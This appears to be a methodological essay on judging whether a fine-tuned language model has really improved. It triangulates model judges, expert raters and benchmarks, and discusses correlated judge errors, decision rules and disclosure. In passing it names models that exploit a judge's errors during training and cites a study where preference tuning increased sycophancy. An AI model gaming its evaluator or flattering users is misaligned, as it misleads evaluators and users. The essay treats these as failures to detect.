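Correlations of this kind require many models, and a team comparing one model with its predecessor has only two. It has to reason about the likely errors of each method instead, as epidemiologists do when they can't run a decisive trial. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines triangulation as integrating results from several approaches that address the same question but whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. Researchers should state the main biases of each approach and, where they can, which way each bias would push the result. Ideally, some of the biases push in opposite directions.

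One of their examples is whether breastfeeding lowers a child's later body mass index. In a British cohort, children who had been breastfed for longer had a lower index, but affluent mothers there were also more likely to breastfeed. In five poorer countries, where affluent mothers were not more likely to breastfeed, the association was absent. In a trial in Belarus, researchers then encouraged half of 17,046 women to breastfeed and found no effect on the children's index. The likely bias in that trial could not easily explain the null result, because the encouragement might also have led to healthier habits, which would have exaggerated any benefit.

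Lawlor and colleagues also ran a negative control, a test in which a real effect is implausible. Breastfeeding was associated with fewer pigeons getting into the home about as strongly as it was associated with less obesity. Since breastfeeding doesn't keep pigeons out, something else about these families probably explained both associations.

The same reasoning applies to a fine-tuned model that writes longer answers. A judge that likes long answers will probably overstate the model's win rate, while busy experts may understate it because they lose patience. If both prefer the new model, length is an unlikely explanation. Analyzing one judge's verdicts with and without a length correction gives weaker evidence, because any other bias of that judge affects both analyses. Lawlor and colleagues likewise do not count applying several statistical methods to one dataset as triangulation.

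They also warn against pooling the results, because pooling assumes that every study gives an unbiased estimate of the same quantity. A win rate and a change in accuracy don't share a unit. Averaging only the win rates doesn't solve the problem, because a larger sample makes a result more precise without making it less biased. Suppose a judge gives the new model 61% on 5,000 prompts and experts give it 53% on 200. The usual weighted average weights each result by its precision, so the judge would count 26 times as much as the experts, and the average would be 60.7%.

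### How shared errors weaken agreement

Even when several proxies estimate the same win rate, their agreement is worth less if their errors have a common cause. Suppose a team has four such proxies, and each has a bias with a standard deviation of 0.05, or five percentage points. The bias of their average then has a standard deviation of

0.05 × √( (1 + 3ρ) / 4 ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two of the biases. If the biases are independent, this is 0.025. If they correlate at 0.6, it is about 0.042, so averaging four proxies has removed only a sixth of the typical bias of one.

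The difference matters for a narrow preference. Suppose the two models are equal, the biases follow a normal distribution, and the samples are large enough to make chance error negligible. The average of four independent proxies will reach 56% or more less than 1% of the time. If their biases have a correlation of 0.6, it will do so about 8% of the time. Adding more proxies of the same kind helps little, since the average of 20 still has a standard deviation of 0.039. Two proxies whose biases correlate at −0.6 do better than four independent ones, with a standard deviation of 0.022, which is why Lawlor and colleagues look for opposing biases.

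*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models often choose the same wrong answer, and that accurate models do so more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

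For model judges, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often several judges erred on the same pairs of answers. Their main panel consisted of five small open models, each with two different prompts. The errors of any two of these ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. They convert such a correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

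number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation).

By this measure the ten judges provided as much information as about 3.5 independent ones.

Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for judges. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A second judge from another developer is therefore far from an independent check.

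Wrong labels in the test set may explain some of this correlation. When a label is wrong, every judge that picks the better answer is marked wrong on the same pair. If 3% of the labels were wrong and all other errors were independent, judges with 92% accuracy would show a correlation of about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the correlation among the ten open judges. But those judges erred on more than a third of the pairs, and a few wrong labels affect the correlation much less when errors are that common.

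These correlations describe errors on single pairs, so none of them is an estimate of the 0.6 in the earlier calculation. Two judges could err on the same pairs without favoring either model overall. To estimate how strongly their biases in the win rate are correlated, a team would need existing human results for many pairs of models. It could then compute each judge's error in the win rate for every pair of models and correlate those errors. Few teams will have enough data, so most should work out their verdict under several values of ρ, including a high one.

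### What a panel of judges adds

Many evaluators take a majority vote among several judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority choice of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

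The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A panel of judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers.

Panels can still be useful despite this result, because a team without human labels can't tell which judge is best. Kohli's individual error rates imply an average accuracy of 67.5%, so the panel improved on a judge picked at random by about 4.5 points. The items were also difficult because the 100 people disagreed on many of them, and a judge that sided with a large minority was counted as wrong.

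A panel can improve more on its best member when the judges look for different things. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) gave ten judges separate criteria, such as truthfulness, clarity and conciseness. The judges' average explained 50% of the variation in preference scores, compared with 35% for the best single judge, and a trained combination explained 58%. The preferences came from personas played by a language model, so the figures may not carry over to human preferences. Still, judges with separate criteria plausibly contribute more than judges who all answer the same question.

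Whatever panel a team uses, it should treat each pair of answers, not each vote, as one observation. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges vote on samples of 100 pairs and tested the results both ways. In one sample, the difference was significant when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent (z = 2.03) but not when they treated the 100 pairs as the observations (z = 1.52). The two tests disagreed in this way in 28% of the samples for one type of prompt, but almost never for mathematics.

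Experts should check unanimous votes as well. Some teams send experts only the pairs on which the judges disagree, so they miss the errors that the judges share. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Suppose two judges agree on 800 of 1,000 pairs and choose the new model in 480 of them, and experts split the other 200 evenly. The new model appears to win 580 of 1,000, or 58%. If experts would have reversed 80 of those 480 wins and none of the judges' other shared verdicts, the models are actually tied at 500 each.

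### From rival explanations to a decision

Triangulation works best when the team chooses its experiments as a set before running any of them. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes it as deliberately selecting complementary approaches, then running them and interpreting their results together. For a fine-tuned model, the procedure has seven steps.

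1. State the target and the smallest margin that would change the decision.
2. List the explanations that could make the new model look better. These usually include a real improvement, a learned style that the proxies like, a judge whose errors training has exploited, and a lost ability that some of the proxies miss.
3. Write down what each explanation predicts for each experiment the team could run, and choose experiments on which the predictions differ.
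4. Fix the decision rule, including the results that will count as "not established".
5. Run every experiment on the list, and keep the results that look bad.
6. Where the results disagree, work out which explanations could produce the disagreement.
7. Name the explanations that the results have not excluded.

Whether a learned style counts as an improvement depends on the target. In *PRISM-X* (2026), preference fine-tuning made models more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user, and people favored both traits in their preference judgments. Those models improved if the target is what users choose on first reading, but perhaps not if it is what they would choose after a month.

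For the fourth step, a dated file is enough. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) asked six models to advise households on whether to vote for cleaner water at various tax rates. This question has no correct answer, but economic theory predicts that support should not fall when a household's income rises. Before the second round, Alexander and Kling saved their predictions about income and region in a version-controlled record so nobody could adjust them afterwards to fit the results. A team evaluating a model can do the same with its table of predictions.

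When results disagree, the team should first check whether chance could explain the gap. If it can't, Campbell and Fiske offer three readings. Both methods may fail to measure the trait, one of them may measure something else, or the trait may not be one thing. For example, a new model might write better summaries and worse code, so that a judge given many summaries and a judge given many programs reach opposite verdicts. Splitting the results by type of prompt will show this, and the team may have to replace "preferred" with two narrower claims.

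### A worked case

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model that writes data-analysis reports. The company wants to know whether professional analysts, given an hour per pair and access to the data, would prefer the new model's reports to the previous model's on requests drawn at random from its traffic. The smallest win rate that would matter is 56%. A model judge labelled the training pairs and also supplies the first win rate.

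The company writes its rule before running any of the experiments. It will call the new model preferred only if the analysts' 95% interval lies entirely above 50%, an outside judge also favors the new model, and the results on the checkable tasks rule out a loss of more than 3 points. It will call the old model preferred if the analysts' interval lies entirely below 50%. Any other combination of results counts as "not established". The table shows the predictions and the results.

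| Explanation | First judge | Second judge, with length control | Analysts | Checkable tasks | Method tested on a known preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Well above 50% | Above 50% | 56% or more | No clear loss | Succeeds |
| Learned style | Well above 50% | Near 50% | Near 50% | No clear loss | May succeed |
| Exploited judge | Well above 50% | Near 50% | 50% or below | No clear loss, or a loss | May succeed |
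| Lost ability | Any result | Any result | Below 50% where the ability matters | Clear loss | May succeed |
| **Result** | **61%** | **54%** | **53% ± 7** | **−1.5 points** | **Succeeded** |

The two most encouraging results do the least to distinguish between the four explanations. Three of the explanations predict the first judge's figure of 61%, and the fourth allows it. The simulation shows that the training method can work when the labels reflect a known preference, but that is compatible with all four. The simulation still makes a real improvement more plausible than it would be for an untried method.

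The second judge gives more information. On 5,000 prompts, 54% is too far from 50% to be chance, which counts somewhat in favor of a real improvement. But a four-point bias could produce the same result by itself, and two strong judges may well share such a bias. The length control could also have removed part of a real gain.

The analysts chose the new model in 106 of 200 comparisons. That count is almost equally probable whether the true win rate is 56% or 50%, so the result favors neither explanation. It does count against the first judge's figure of 61%, because 106 wins are about ten times as probable if the true win rate is 50% as if it is 61%.

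Suppose the checkable tasks include 1,000 calculations. The old model was right and the new model wrong on 55 of them, and the new model was right and the old model wrong on 40. The new model's accuracy is therefore 1.5 points lower, with a 95% interval from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.4. The company can't be sure there was any loss, but it also can't rule out the three-point loss it said it would not accept.

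The new model fails two of the rule's three conditions, so the verdict is "not established". The explanations can also be true together. The table is consistent with analysts preferring the new model 54% of the time because its reports are better organised, the first judge adding seven points for length, and the model having become slightly worse at arithmetic.

Two further tests need only computing time. The second judge is a different model and also controls for length, so the company can't tell which difference lowered the win rate from 61% to 54%. To find out, it should run both judges with and without the control. If length is the cause, the control should lower both judges' figures by similar amounts. If the first judge's own quirks are the cause, its figure should stay near 61% with the control, and the second judge's should be near 54% without it. The company can also run 4,000 calculations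 instead of 1,000, which would halve the width of the interval around the loss.

A negative control would help the company interpret the judges' figures. The company could fine-tune another copy of the old model to match the length and layout of the new model's answers, using examples chosen without regard to the quality of the analysis. If the first judge gives this copy 59% against the old model, that judge would probably have given the new model a high score even without better analysis.

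These tests would show why the judges favor the new model, but only more comparisons by analysts can show whether analysts favor it too. To detect a win rate of 56%, the company needs 731 comparisons. If it planned a second look before it saw the first 200, it can count those and collect about 530 more, which would take the same ten analysts under three weeks at an hour each. Otherwise it should collect 731 new ones. A third model judge would be much quicker, but its bias would be as uncertain as that of the first two.

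### Three published evaluations

The published study closest to this procedure is the online DPO experiment by Oh and colleagues, who reported benchmark accuracy alongside the judges' win rates. Benchmarks were a well-chosen second experiment because real improvement and lost ability would affect benchmark results differently, and they showed that several models were damaged.

The benchmarks can't distinguish a real improvement from a model exploiting the judge, and the judge that measured each win rate had also labelled the training pairs. Scoring each trained model with the judges that labelled the other models' training pairs would have taken little extra work. The main conclusion, that selecting informative pairs brings no consistent gain over drawing them at random, is better supported. The same judge scored both variants, so a bias that favors both about equally largely cancels out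 when they are compared.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) adds the missing human check. A small classifier that reads the model's internal activations supplied most of the training labels. A model judge scored the main results because a human study of the same size was impractical. For six comparisons between models, four annotators also judged 250 pairs of answers per comparison without knowing which model had written which answer. The annotators and the judge favored the same model in all six.

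The agreement makes it less likely that those six results came from exploiting the judge. It is weaker evidence about the other comparisons and about small margins. In one case people preferred the new model's answer 76.2% of the time, even though its opponent had learned from 50,000 original labels. A judge can get the direction of such a large difference right while being several points off. With 250 comparisons, only a win rate of about 60% or more is likely to be statistically significant. Style could also have swayed the annotators and the judge in the same direction.

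*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest decision rules. The study fine-tuned two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to coach dental hygiene students, using example answers rather than comparisons. Five judges scored the models on seven criteria. The rule required all the local judges that had passed an earlier screening, and at least one commercial judge, to find a clear difference in the same direction, with no judge opposed.

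Granite led in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and criterion, but no criterion met the rule, so the researchers call their choice of Granite only "a lean". The 29 leads are not independent evidence, because all five judges read the same answers. Some of Qwen's answers had been cut off, which could lower its scores on several criteria at once.

The screening of the judges also has a weakness. A local judge passed if its scores matched those of the commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges matched each other. This favors judges that resemble one another, including those that make the same errors. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that judges can agree and still be inaccurate, but they have not yet carried out the final stage, a comparison with dental hygiene experts.

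### When weak proxies agree

A sceptic may say that if no single proxy is trustworthy, several together are no better. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gives a possible example. It compared models' reports of their own behaviour with ratings by three model judges and by 151 people. For how well a model adapts to and engages with users, the self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A researcher who had only the self-reports and the judges' ratings would have seen fairly good agreement and missed the weaker match with people's ratings. Contreras treats the gap between the correlations as suggestive, because the study had only 25 models and a single borderline test.

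Internal consistency doesn't answer the objection either. The two newest models that Alexander and Kling tested passed every check from economic theory that could be scored, but their estimates of the value of cleaner water were about four and six times as high as people's.

Agreement among proxies is weaker evidence of improvement if they would often agree without one. Suppose a team starts with even odds that its model improved, then gets three favorable results, each twice as probable if the model improved as if it didn't. If the results are independent given the truth, the odds rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If the three proxies always err together, they count as one result, and the probability is 67%. If instead each proxy would favor the new model whether or not it had improved, the probability stays at 50%, however many proxies agree. A panel of judges that all like the new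 model's style may come close to this last case.

A team can choose proxies that would disagree if the improvement weren't real. A favorable result is most valuable when it comes from a method with a known bias against the new model. If a judge that usually prefers short answers picks the new model's longer ones, length bias can't be the reason. Weak proxies can also rule out explanations. If the model's score on a multiple-choice test clearly falls by ten points, the team can no longer claim that the model kept all its abilities.

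A team that has past human evaluations can test the whole procedure on pairs of models for which it already knows the result. Suppose it applies its decision rule to the old proxy results, reaches a verdict on 20 pairs, and is right about 18. The rule is probably useful, but the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 68% to 99%. The old pairs should include some in which the same kind of training made the model worse. A team without past human evaluations can defend its choice of proxies only by argument, and it should say so.

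### What to disclose

Readers can check such a verdict only if the team publishes more than its win rates. An evaluation report should include the following.

- **The target.** Give the judges, prompts, opponent, time and tools, and the smallest margin that would have changed the decision.
- **The training signal.** Name every model and group of people that wrote, filtered, labelled or scored the training data, and say how each judge in the evaluation is related to them.
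- **The plan.** Include the rival explanations, their predictions and the decision rule, with the date on which the team fixed them and any later changes.
- **Every experiment and version.** List the proxies that gave unwelcome results or that the team abandoned, and state how many checkpoints or versions it compared before choosing this one.
- **The results.** For each proxy give the number of prompts and separate pairs, the interval, the ties, and any skipped, missing or cut-off answers.
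- **The likely biases.** For each proxy say which model its main bias probably favors, and what the evidence for that is.
- **The overlap between proxies.** Say which of them used the same prompts, outputs or judges, and report how often the judges made the same error on pairs with trusted labels.
- **The human judges.** Give their number, qualifications and time per comparison, how often they agreed with one another, and whether they had labelled any training data.
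- **The verdict.** State it in the terms of the decision rule, together with the explanations that remain possible and the experiment that would best separate them.
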